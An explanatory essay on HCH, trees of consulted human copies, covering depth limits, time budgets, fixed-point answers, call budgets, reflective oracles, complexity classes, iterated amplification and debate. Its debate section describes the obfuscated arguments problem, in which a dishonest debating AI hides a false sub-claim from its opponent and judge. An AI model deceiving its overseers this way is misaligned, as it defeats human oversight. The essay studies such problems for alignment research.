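# Depth limits and time per copy in trees of consulted human copies

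## The tree of copies and its two settings

A consultation tree is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, each of whom may consult further copies. It is meant to define precisely a person's idealized judgment, which is what the person would conclude if they could think longer and better than they actually can. The best-known version comes from *Humans Consulting HCH*, a January 2016 post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), who republished it in 2018. Christiano imagines a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question as Hugh would with access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without a specified limit. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting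 HCH".

Christiano explained the motive in an earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*. The answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to others. How long a flight takes depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on the competence of each member, and so on. Someone who already had the right answer to every related question would be well placed to answer the first. So Christiano defines a person's "considered judgment" about a question as what they would write after working on it for a few days with all the ordinary tools (programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle that instantly returns their considered judgment about any other question. Each of the oracle's answers is what the person would write after the same process applied to that other question.

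In 2016 Christiano called HCH the best way then known to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. HCH is precise because it is defined in concrete terms: a person, a question, a length of time and a rule about who may ask whom. *Epistemology of HCH*, a later essay on how to interpret the idea, contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they had all the facts, had time to weigh every option and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. That definition lists the qualities a good judgment should have but leaves open how anyone would arrive at one. HCH instead describes a procedure without guaranteeing that its answers would have those qualities, so a defender of HCH has to argue that they would.

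### A tree of four copies

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* contains a tree small enough to follow by hand. Ought, a research organisation, studied how to divide thinking tasks among many people, and each person in its scheme has 15 minutes. The top copy receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?" in a workspace that has the question, a body where sub-questions and their answers will appear, and a space for the reply. The copy asks for 300 × 5019 and gets back 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets back 250,950. It needs no help with 1 × 5019, so its last sub-question is the sum 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019. It gets back 1,761,669 and sends that as the reply.

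A separate copy handles each of the three sub-questions, in a workspace of the same kind that shows only that sub-question. The copy who works out 300 × 5019 cannot know that the original number was 351. That copy could also ask for help, say by requesting 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros to the answer, which would add another level to the tree. The third sub-question contains the answers to the first two, so a copy can use the answers it has received to decide what to ask next. Information passes only between a copy and whoever asked it the question, so the copies working on 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 never communicate, and only the top copy could notice if their results did not fit together.

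### Depth, branching, time and message size

The depth *d* of a tree is the number of levels below the top copy. The branching factor *b* is the number of copies that each copy may consult. The time budget *t* is how long one copy may think. The message size limits how much a question or an answer may hold. The tree for the multiplication above has *d* = 1, *b* = 3 and *t* = 15 minutes.

A depth limit makes the definition easy to state without self-reference. At depth 0, the person answers alone within time *t*. At depth 1, the person has the same time but consults depth-0 copies. In general, the copy at the top of a depth-*d* tree consults copies who each head a tree of depth *d* − 1. Without the limit, the definition is circular, and more than one set of answers may satisfy it.

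If every copy uses all its questions, there is one copy at the top, *b* on the next level, *b*² on the one after, and so on. The total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1), for *b* greater than 1.

With *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, the formula gives 4 copies, as in the multiplication example. With *b* = 10, it gives 1,111 copies for *d* = 3 and 1,111,111,111 for *d* = 9. The total amount of thinking is the number of copies times *t*, so doubling the time budget doubles the total, while adding one level multiplies it by roughly *b*.

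The largest of those trees comes from a commenter on the HCH post, who asked what problems a tree could solve if each person had one day and ten questions and the tree had ten levels (depth 9, since the top copy occupies the first level). The copies in such a tree would think for about three million years in total, but none for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that the tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass one another references to stored material, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Both remarks may be right, but it is unclear how much of the thinking remains useful when it is divided into single days.

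All of this arithmetic assumes that a copy's clock stops while it waits for answers. If the clock kept running, the entire tree would have to finish within the top copy's 15 minutes, which, as Ought points out, would defeat the purpose of asking anyone. In a thought experiment, the length of the pause doesn't matter. The ten-level tree would take ten days if every copy sent out all its questions at once, and three million years if each copy asked one question at a time and waited for the reply, but each copy would experience only one day either way.

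Real people cannot be paused while they wait for answers to their sub-questions, so Ought considered three workarounds. One is to pause only the official timer, which gives the person extra, uncounted time to think. Another is to bring in a new worker after each answer, who continues from the notes in the workspace but loses anything the previous worker did not write down. The third is to require the person to write a simple program in advance for combining the answers. Ought preferred the second. This choice can make a short time budget more restrictive, since a 15-minute session with three sub-questions becomes four shorter sessions by four people.

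Rafael Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the human *h* and the time *t* that each human has to think. A person's enlightened judgment, in this sense, is undefined until someone chooses *t*. Hugh with five minutes per copy and Hugh with a month per copy define different trees, and the two might disagree even at unlimited depth. Harth thought it unclear whether any human exists for whom an hour per copy would yield superintelligent answers. That depends on some form of the factored cognition hypothesis, the conjecture that people can break difficult thinking into small pieces and solve each piece separately.

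Christiano's earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, had already set a minimum for both parameters. It concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that an adult with only a few seconds per question would not do well either. An adult with a few days knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. Christiano hoped that such an adult is above a threshold past which the procedure works for nearly anything, but he claimed only that there was a good chance of this.

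### Weak and strong trees

Message size matters because a copy learns about the wider problem only through the question it receives. Christiano first allowed a gigabyte for each question and each answer. A person with 15 minutes could read perhaps 4,000 words of that, so when time budgets are short, reading time is usually the tighter limit. Ought gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements, which is too long even to give to the first copy.

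One way around this problem is to use pointers, which are references that let a copy pass on material without reading it. In Ought's version of the multiplication with pointers, a copy sees only "What is #1 * #2?", where each mark stands for a hidden number. The copy can open a mark to see the number, or ask another copy whether #1 equals 1 without seeing the number itself. A copy could summarise a book the same way, opening a few sentences at a time, with each passage containing a pointer to the next.

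In weak HCH, each copy answers once, in plain text, and then drops out. In strong HCH, messages can contain pointers to data or to other copies, and a copy can ask follow-up questions of someone it has already consulted. The original definition describes the weak tree, but Alex Zhu reports in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, that Christiano had come to use plain "HCH" for the strong tree. According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, if there is no depth limit and the copies are idealized as efficient algorithms, weak trees can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, while strong trees can solve every problem that a computer can decide at all.

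### A definition and a training target

People put the tree to two uses, and a setting that costs nothing in one can be ruinous in the other.

If the tree only serves to define idealized judgment, nobody ever has to run it. The definition can therefore assume a billion copies, stopped clocks and a year of thinking per copy, just as a physics problem can assume a frictionless surface. The only reason to prefer a shallow tree or a short time budget is then that it would give a better answer, meaning one that the person has more reason to accept as their own.

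The other use is as a target for training AI. In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for building capable systems out of human judgment, a person answers questions while consulting an AI model, and developers train the model to imitate the person's assisted answers. The person then consults the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Evan Hubinger (2020) shows why this leads to the tree in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The first model imitates the person working alone, which is a tree of depth 0. A person who consults that model is the top of a tree of depth 1, and a model trained to imitate the pair can serve as the helper for depth 2. Each round adds a level, and the limit is HCH, though only with a perfect predictor and infinite data, model size and training time.

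An extra level adds fairly little human labour, because it requires another round of training examples but not the billion people who would fill out the tree. Giving each copy more time is expensive, because a real person has to spend the full time budget producing each example. If a round needs ten thousand examples, it would take a little over one year of full-time work at 15 minutes each, 40 years at a working day each, and 800 years at a working month each. Yudkowsky made this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique with Christiano's replies inserted. He said that the copies in Christiano's scheme live for one day because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. The familiar picture of very deep trees with very brief copies therefore owes a good deal to the price of training data, and was never based on an argument that brief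 thinking gives the best account of what a person would conclude.

The link between trained systems and the tree is also looser than the picture of nested people suggests. Zhu warns that no system produced along the way has to think like an HCH, and that the boxes of the tree should hold a cautious AI assistant rather than a human. Christiano's HCH post distinguishes the ideal from a version that a given prediction algorithm could realize, in which the algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. A flaw in the ideal tree would be a reason to worry about the trained system, though a sound tree would not show that the system is safe.

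### Safer, or only poorer

For both uses, it matters whether limiting the tree's depth and each copy's thinking time makes the answer safer or only worse. Zhu describes starting training from a system whose makers restrict how long it may reflect, so that it is too limited to do anything dangerous that its overseer could not recognise. Christiano saw a similar trade-off in the person at the centre, where a more guarded human makes the whole system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

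Yudkowsky's critique gives a reason to doubt that limiting each copy's time makes the tree safer at all. When Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on what a large tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass along the phone numbers of other people, while nobody has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky named this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who produces sensible Chinese by following written rules for handling the characters, without understanding a word. A good person's values can guide only what that person understands. If a tree arrives at a plan that no single copy understands, the copies' good values don't protect against it, and copies with less time can understand less. Yudkowsky was noticeably more comfortable with a civilization of long-lived Christianos.

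Christiano accepted that a system made of well-meaning parts can still pursue bad ends. He replied that this happens through particular pressures inside the system, which designers can try to keep out, and that even people with little time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. He traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how far people can break cognitive work into parts, and proposed to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the tests.

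## Whether a tree without a depth limit gives a definite answer

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a large tree's answer would be any good, which assumes that the tree has one particular answer. A tree with a depth limit always does. Suppose that the person is predictable, so that the same question and the same replies from below always lead them to write the same thing. Now imagine a table with a reply to every possible question. Table *A*₀ contains what the person writes alone, table *A*₁ what they write when they can look up replies in *A*₀, and so on. If *F* is the step from one table to the next, then

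*A*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*A*ₙ) for every depth *n*.

Each step has only one result, so each depth has only one table. (If the person is unpredictable, each depth has one set of probabilities instead.)

A tree without a limit has no bottom level to start from. Its definition requires only that copies at every level use the same table, so that *A* = *F*(*A*). Such a table is a fixed point of *F*, meaning that a person who looks up replies in it writes the same replies it already contains. An equation like this can have one solution, several or none.

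Without a depth limit, the equation can have more than one solution or none. Suppose Hugh answers every yes-or-no question by asking a copy the same question and repeating the reply. A table that contains "yes" satisfies the equation, and so does one that contains "no". If Hugh instead gives the opposite of the copy's reply, neither table satisfies the equation, because his answer always differs from the one in the table.

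A third rule does give a definite answer without a depth limit. Hugh adds two numbers by himself, but he splits a longer list in half, gives each half to a copy and adds the two replies. If he has a longer list and nobody to consult, or if a copy tells him "don't know", he replies "don't know". The table below shows the answers under all three rules as depth increases, assuming that the bottom copy guesses "yes" under the first two.

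| Rule | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reply from below | yes | yes | yes | yes | "yes" and "no" both work |
| Say the opposite | yes | no | yes | no | no solution |
| Add the numbers 1 to 8 by halves | don't know | don't know | 36 | 36 | 36 |

### Sub-questions that get smaller

In the comments under Christiano's HCH post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same, and so must the next copy. If some copy far down answers alone, something must make it behave differently from the copy above. Kennaway wondered whether that copy would know its own level. Kennaway also asked, if the other copies only relayed the last one's answer, what anyone would gain over Hugh answering directly.

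Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an endless tower of copies who do no work. But Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and divide the ones that are too complicated. Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture that Hugh could prove if he had three lemmas, so he asks for each one separately. The copy who gets the first lemma may need three smaller ones, and a copy who gets one of those may see a proof immediately. The last copy stops because his question is easy, so he doesn't need to know that he is the last.

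If every chain of sub-questions ends in a question that Hugh answers alone, the equation has exactly one solution. All solutions must agree on those final questions, because Hugh looks nothing up to answer them. They must then agree on the questions that depend only on those, and so on up the tree. The answer to a question also stops changing once the tree is deep enough for that question's longest chain, as the answer to the sum does at depth 2. The proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* also deals with computations that are certain to halt.

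Kennaway restated the condition as a rule that Hugh may ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own, by some measure that cannot keep shrinking forever. Kennaway then objected that the machine would only give the answer Hugh would have reached without it, though perhaps faster. This is true of a Hugh with unlimited time and a perfect memory, but the real Hugh has neither, so getting that answer at all would be a success.

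A more serious difficulty is that many questions have no obvious size, as a list has a length or a number has digits. The flight in Christiano's earlier example depends on congestion at the destination, which depends on when other flights arrive, which depends on congestion. Christiano expected a sensible adult to ask "How should I approach this question?", but that is no smaller than the original question, and a copy who receives it could reasonably ask how to approach it.

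Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down a number recording how far he has divided the problem, or the whole chain of questions so far, so that a copy could notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A copy could also reply that it had made no progress. But reading the chain takes time. A person can read roughly 4,000 words in 15 minutes, which is a chain of 200 questions at 20 words each. A copy would also notice a loop only if an earlier question came back in a recognisable form, which never happens when each question asks how to approach the previous one.

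### The universal answer

A commenter on the same post, cousin_it, raised a worse possibility. HCH might return a "universal answer" *U*, a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving *U* as their own answer. If Hugh consults a copy about every question, a table with *U* in every entry satisfies the equation. Nobody has to come up with *U*, because each copy writes it only after reading it in another copy's reply.

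In a finite tree, a copy can read *U* only if some copy below wrote it without having read it first. A depth limit therefore excludes a universal answer that exists only because the copies repeat one another, but not a persuasive message that one copy invents and others pass on. Even in an unlimited tree, *U* cannot reach a question whose chains of consultation all end, because the copies at the ends answer without consulting anyone.

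In cousin_it's other example, which involves no brainwashing, HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists and maintain that nobody can communicate the proof. If Hugh believes whatever his copies believe about this, a table in which every copy is convinced satisfies the equation, and so does a table in which none are. Hugh is following the "repeat" rule here, but the example is more realistic than *U* because a sensible person might adopt the rule in this form, since people often have good reason to trust a careful copy of themselves.

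Christiano agreed that if some chains of questions never end, choosing the human does not settle what HCH is, and a whole class of solutions remains. He wrote that if one of them is bad, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Users of HCH cannot rely on an existing definition of good judgment to choose the best of its solutions, because the purpose of HCH is to define good judgment. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a similar problem for a machine that predicts stock prices. If the machine predicts a fall, people sell and the price falls, and a predicted rise can come true in the same way. To choose the prediction that is better for humanity, the machine would need a standard of what is better, but one reason to build a mere predictor was to avoid needing such a standard.

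cousin_it pointed out that it is also uncertain which solution a trained system would reach. With perfect imitation, iterated amplification would go through *A*₀, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, without jumping to a table full of *U*. The definition of Christiano's version for a given prediction algorithm has no starting point like *A*₀, and a person who always writes *U* would be very easy to predict.

### Dividing a budget of calls

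The simplest way to end every chain is to stop it at a fixed depth. Ought instead considers a call budget, which limits the total number of copies that a question may use. HCH is the case with an unlimited budget. Ought wants a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough. Giving that guarantee requires defining what the system does with a finite number of calls.

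Ought takes its bookkeeping from ALBA, Christiano's software implementation of amplification. Each copy receives a budget along with its question. When it consults another copy, it states the most that copy may spend from the budget. The other copy's reply includes the amount it actually spent, which the first copy subtracts from its own budget. For example, a copy with a budget of 100 calls might allow 40 for its first sub-question. If the answer takes only 25, the copy has 75 left.

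Each call uses up some of the budget, so every chain ends. But a budget restricts the shape of the tree much less than a depth limit does. With ten questions per copy and a depth of three, there are up to 1,110 copies below the top one, and no chain can have more than three of them. A budget of 1,110 calls could allow the same tree, a single chain of 1,110 copies, or a tree that uses nearly all its calls on the one lemma that turns out to be hard.

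The copies therefore have to guess which sub-questions are hard before anyone has worked on them. A copy that allows too many calls for a sub-question gets the unused ones back. If it allows too few, it gets a poor answer and can ask again with a larger allowance, but it loses the calls used in the first attempt. A budget also doesn't fix a bad rule. If each copy gives the opposite of the next copy's answer and passes on all the calls it has left, the final answer depends on whether the original budget was odd or even.

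### What happens as the tree gets deeper

Once a tree has a limit, Kennaway's question about whether the last copy knows its level matters because a copy who doesn't know may spend most of its 15 minutes dividing a question into parts that nobody will answer. Ought also describes a simpler arrangement in which workers take turns on a single task, and each worker sees the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer.

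Knowing how many levels remain also has drawbacks, because a copy who knows that four remain may treat a question differently from one who knows that three remain. The step *F* then changes from level to level, so there is less reason to expect the answers to settle. Reusing work also becomes harder. Vaniver noted that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times on different branches. One stored reply could replace all those proofs, but only if the reply would have been the same everywhere in the tree.

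Rafael Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, defined an unlimited tree of trained predictors as the limit of a series of finite ones, and observed that nobody could reach this limit because it would take infinitely many training steps. The limit might not exist. If messages have a maximum length, the number of possible tables is finite, so the series *A*₀, *A*₁, *A*₂, … must eventually return to an earlier table and repeat from there. If two consecutive tables are identical, all the answers have settled. But under "say the opposite", the series alternates between two tables forever.

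Comparing the answers to one question at a few depths cannot establish which of these will happen. When the question is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8, the answer is "don't know" at depths 0 and 1, which looks settled, but it is 36 at depth 2.

It helps if the bottom copy says "I don't know" instead of guessing. The "repeat" rule then gives "I don't know" at every depth. The "opposite" rule can do so too, since a copy who hears "I don't know" has nothing to reverse. More generally, if extra depth can only replace "I don't know" with an answer and can never change an answer already given, each reply changes at most once and so settles.

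People should sometimes change their answers, for instance when a deeper tree finds a flaw in an argument. Ought has a scheme that allows this by starting with "I don't know" as the reply to each question and letting later workers improve it step by step. Whenever a reply changes, the system marks the question above it for another look. Ought suggests that going through all the workspaces repeatedly may be good enough if the aim is to reach good answers eventually. But if the questions are circular, the revisions could continue forever.

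### Reflective oracles

The "say the opposite" rule does have a solution if copies may answer at random. If the copy below says "yes" with probability *p*, Hugh says "yes" with probability 1 − *p*, and the two probabilities are equal when *p* is one half. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) develops a general theory of such solutions. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what computer programs will output. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, much as a person in HCH consults HCH.

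Each query tests whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number *p*. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. For example, a program can query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is more than one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

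Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle always exists. They also showed how to find one for a finite set of queries, as long as the programs query the oracle only about one another and each does so a limited number of times. Their method turns the queries into a game and calculates a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. A tree without a depth limit but with a fixed message size and branching factor resembles this case, because its copies can choose from only finitely many questions and each may ask only a few.

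But there may be many reflective oracles. If a program asks whether it will probably output 1 and then does what the oracle predicts, the oracle may always answer "yes", always answer "no" or flip a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players play that equilibrium. For two drivers choosing a side of the road, one oracle could therefore send both to the left and another could send both to the right. Allowing random answers also doesn't rule out the universal answer, which already satisfies the equation.

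*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to players who learn about one another over an infinite game. It also covers programs that never output anything, as when two players simulate each other. The oracle's probabilities must still add up to 1, so the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs. If such a program never calls the oracle, any division is allowed. By analogy, a question that copies pass down forever could receive an answer, but an arbitrary one.

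Wyeth and colleagues also extend an earlier proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make guesses that get as close to the oracle as anyone likes, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Someone could use such a program to pick one solution for an unlimited tree, but that would be no reason to think the solution represents the person's best judgment.

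An ordinary reflective oracle is too powerful to represent a tree with limited resources, because a copy could ask it for the result of any computation that halts, however long. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a weaker kind, in which calls cannot raise the time limit set at the start. Without this rule, limiting each program's running time would not be enough, because a program could work briefly and then query the oracle about a version of itself with an exponentially higher limit. After enough such calls, some version would have time to simulate any given program that halts. With the rule, only finitely many queries are possible, so some consistent set of answers should exist, although a commenter said that the existence proof did not yet seem rigorous.

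Under this proposal, calls may keep the same time limit indefinitely, so programs can still ask about one another in circles, and several sets of answers may be consistent. With Ought's call budget, each copy can make fewer calls than the copy that consulted it, so no chain of calls can return to the same question with the same budget, and the tree has exactly one answer.

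## What extra levels let the tree compute

A depth limit gives the tree one definite answer, but it also restricts which questions the tree can answer correctly. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they need, gives a way to measure this restriction. To use it, we have to simplify drastically and replace the person with a procedure that follows any instructions without error and runs in polynomial time.

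A procedure runs in polynomial time if it answers a question of *n* characters within some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential time grows roughly as 2^*n*, which doubles with every added character. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2^*n* is about 10³⁰. Here *n* is always the length of the question at the top of the tree, and the same polynomial in *n* limits both the time budget and the message size at every level.

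Four classes of problems matter here. P contains the problems that a procedure can solve in polynomial time, so it represents what one copy can do alone. PSPACE contains those solvable with polynomial memory and no time limit. A procedure can run for longer than polynomial time within that memory because it can erase its notes and reuse the space. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, which also allows exponential memory. R contains every decidable problem, meaning one for which some program always halts with the right answer. Each class includes the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P, and they widely believe that PSPACE lies strictly between the two.

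### Constant depth and polynomial depth

A copy cannot ask more questions than it has time to write. If each copy has *n*² steps, it can consult at most *n*² others, so a tree of depth 3 has at most about *n*⁶ copies at the bottom and does about *n*⁸ steps of work. For any constant depth *d*, the total is about *n*^(2*d*+2), which is still a polynomial. A single polynomial-time procedure could therefore do the work of the whole tree, and going from depth 3 to depth 4 keeps the tree in P. Extra levels still add computation at any given *n*. At *n* = 100, one copy has 10,000 steps and the depth-3 tree has up to 10¹⁶. Complexity classes don't capture this gain because they describe only how work grows with *n*.

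The tree can compute more when its depth can grow with the question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting the prime numbers below 2^*n*. In a tree, copies can do this by repeatedly splitting the range in half, as Hugh did with a long list of numbers he had to add. A copy at the bottom has a single number and checks whether it is prime, which takes only polynomial time. Counting the primes below about a million this way takes two million copies but only 20 levels.

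Halving also works for following a machine through a long computation. To find the machine's state 1,024 steps from now, a copy asks a second copy for the state after 512 steps, then gives that state to a third copy and asks for the state 512 steps later. Ten levels down, each copy carries out a single step. Each added level doubles the number of steps the tree can follow, so 40 levels cover about a trillion. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many possible states, and if it halts, it does so before repeating one, so a polynomial number of levels is enough to follow it to the end. Its whole state fits in one message. A tree of polynomial depth can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

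The tree can solve only problems in PSPACE, because one machine with polynomial memory can simulate the entire tree. The machine runs the top copy until that copy asks a question, then stores its notes and starts the copy below. When a copy replies, the machine erases that copy's work and resumes the copy that asked. It stores only one chain of unfinished copies at a time, from the top of the tree to the current one. For the ten-level tree with ten questions per copy, that means at most ten workspaces, although the tree has more than a billion copies. The simulation may take exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

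### Exponentially deep chains

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE with a strategy that uses far more levels than halving does. In this strategy, each copy carries out one step of the machine and sends the machine's whole memory to the next copy. A commenter then sketched a way to reach EXP. Hubinger had been preparing a similar argument and published a full proof in July 2020.

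A machine running for exponential time can fill more memory than any message can hold. In the proof, each copy therefore asks about only one small piece of memory at one moment. The machine is a Turing machine, an idealized computer whose head moves along a tape of cells. At each step the head reads the symbol beneath it and, according to the machine's current state, writes a new symbol and moves by at most one cell.

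Suppose a copy has to report the machine's state and the symbol under the head after step *i*. It asks three questions about step *i* − 1:

- What were the state and the symbol under the head?
- What symbol was just to the left of the head?
- What symbol was just to the right?

The machine's rules then determine the answer. Other copies must find the symbol at some distance *j* from the head after step *i*. Each asks for the state and symbol at step *i* − 1 and works out which way the head moved. It then either finds the new symbol from the rules or asks what was in that cell one step earlier. At step 0 everything about the machine is known, so the copy answers without consulting other copies. The top copy asks about a step by which the machine must have halted, and learns from the answer whether it accepted or rejected.

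The questions stay short because even a number as large as 2^50, about 1.1 quadrillion, takes only 51 binary digits to write. But each question leads to questions about the step before, so a computation of 1.1 quadrillion steps needs a tree 1.1 quadrillion levels deep. All the chains end at step 0, so the tree still has exactly one answer, but a polynomial depth limit rules the strategy out. With *n* = 50 and a limit of *n*², the tree stops after 2,500 levels. Halving doesn't help, because the copy would have to receive the machine's entire memory at the halfway point. No other strategy would work within the limit either, unless PSPACE and EXP are the same class, because a tree of polynomial depth with plain-text messages can only solve problems in PSPACE.

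Hubinger's proofs give only lower bounds on what the trees can compute, but for weak trees whose chains all end, EXP is also the upper bound. Messages of polynomial length allow only exponentially many different questions, and a chain that ends cannot contain the same question twice. A computer could therefore fill in the tables *A*₀, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, and the top answer would stop changing within exponentially many rounds.

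### What pointers add

In strong HCH, a copy can pass on the machine's tape without reading all of it. Hubinger has the copies store the tape as two linked lists, one running left from the head and one running right. A copy reads the few cells near the head, carries out one step and passes on pointers to the updated lists. This takes the same amount of work whether the tape has a hundred cells or a trillion, so the tree can simulate any machine that eventually halts, and can therefore decide every problem in R. This is an extreme idealization, since it assumes unlimited storage and pointers that take no resources to use, however much data they refer to.

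Pointers also make a depth limit less restrictive. Combined with halving, they let a copy ask for the tape 2^(*k*−1) steps ahead, receive a pointer to it, and pass that pointer to the copy who handles the second half. A polynomial number of levels then covers an exponential number of steps, however long the tape grows. So a strong tree of polynomial depth can already solve every problem in EXP. It cannot solve problems outside EXP, because a tree of that depth has at most exponentially many copies, each doing polynomial work. The table gives the class for each combination, assuming that every chain ends.

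| Depth limit | Plain-text messages | Messages with pointers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | P | P |
| Polynomial in *n* | PSPACE | EXP |
| None | EXP | R |

### Debate needs fewer levels

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an alternative to amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. Irving and colleagues compared the two methods using the example of a person who is choosing a holiday from a long list of destinations and can reliably say which of any two is better.

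A debate needs two statements to pick the best destination from a list. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice's only safe choice is the best. The tree has to run something like a knockout tournament, in which each copy compares the winners that two other copies report. A thousand destinations take ten levels and a million take 20, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

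Debate avoids those levels because Bob does the search internally and already knows of a better destination if there is one, whereas in the tree the copies have to do the search themselves. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training an adversary to choose the sub-questions. That is attractive in a training method, but less so in a definition of idealized judgment. The tree's answer depends only on the person, while a two-statement debate also depends on a supremely capable opponent, whom the definition has to assume.

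A debate with a single statement that a judge can check reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify even if they are hard to find. Each further round takes it up one step in a series of classes that mathematicians believe keep getting larger. A tree stays in P at any constant depth. Once the number of rounds or levels can grow polynomially, debate and the plain-text tree both reach PSPACE. Debate also loses its early advantage on questions whose answer depends on every item. To settle a dispute about the average of a large data set, the debaters have to narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller subsets, which takes logarithmic depth.

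### Checking a deep tree without visiting all of it

The 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory concerns what happens without it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the main obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know that one exists. In their protocol, the opponent instead estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the first debater has to show where an estimate is wrong. An honest opponent can then win with computing power comparable to the dishonest debater's. However, some correct arguments also lose, namely those whose conclusion depends on tiny changes in the probabilities. The corrected version of July 2026 fixes an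 error in how the original proof defined this condition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to set a minimum chance of finding an error at each level. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice asserts that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 assertions must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one at random. The debate then continues on the paper he picked. If Alice had asserted that only 50 papers did, a single error would leave her without a majority, and Bob could win by objecting that her argument is too fragile.

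Let *ρ* be the measure of fragility, which is 4 in the first case. With *d* levels, a random path from top to bottom exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With three levels and 99 sub-claims per claim, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but each path exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 paths give 99% confidence. Li and colleagues also proved that any method that can only put questions to the human judge, without seeing how the judge works, needs at least on the order of *ρ*^*d* checks. Each level therefore multiplies the number of checks needed by *ρ*. For a long sum or a proof, where one wrong part invalidates the whole, *ρ* equals the number of parts, so sampling does not reduce the number of checks.

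Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater because they doubt that two AI systems will be evenly matched or that one of them will be truthful. They too need a computation that tolerates errors. If the result stays the same when a small fraction *ε* of the human answers are wrong, one of their methods verifies it with a number of human judgements proportional to 1/*ε*, whatever the computation's size.

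If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can do very little work, even for fragile computations. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads about 20 bits. So in principle, someone could settle a dispute about a very deep tree by examining one copy's work, as long as Bob can find the right copy.

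### Perfect copies and impossible machines

Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* questioned whether any of this applies to real systems. One argued that a perfectly trained HCH would solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do at scale. The commenter concluded that no machine could be a perfectly trained HCH, so safety arguments that assume perfect training would not cover the machines people build. Hubinger broadly agreed but did not think this counted against the proposals, which he said need guarantees that also hold when training is imperfect. Irving and colleagues had already described their own results as only analogies, which assume that judges never err and debaters play perfectly.

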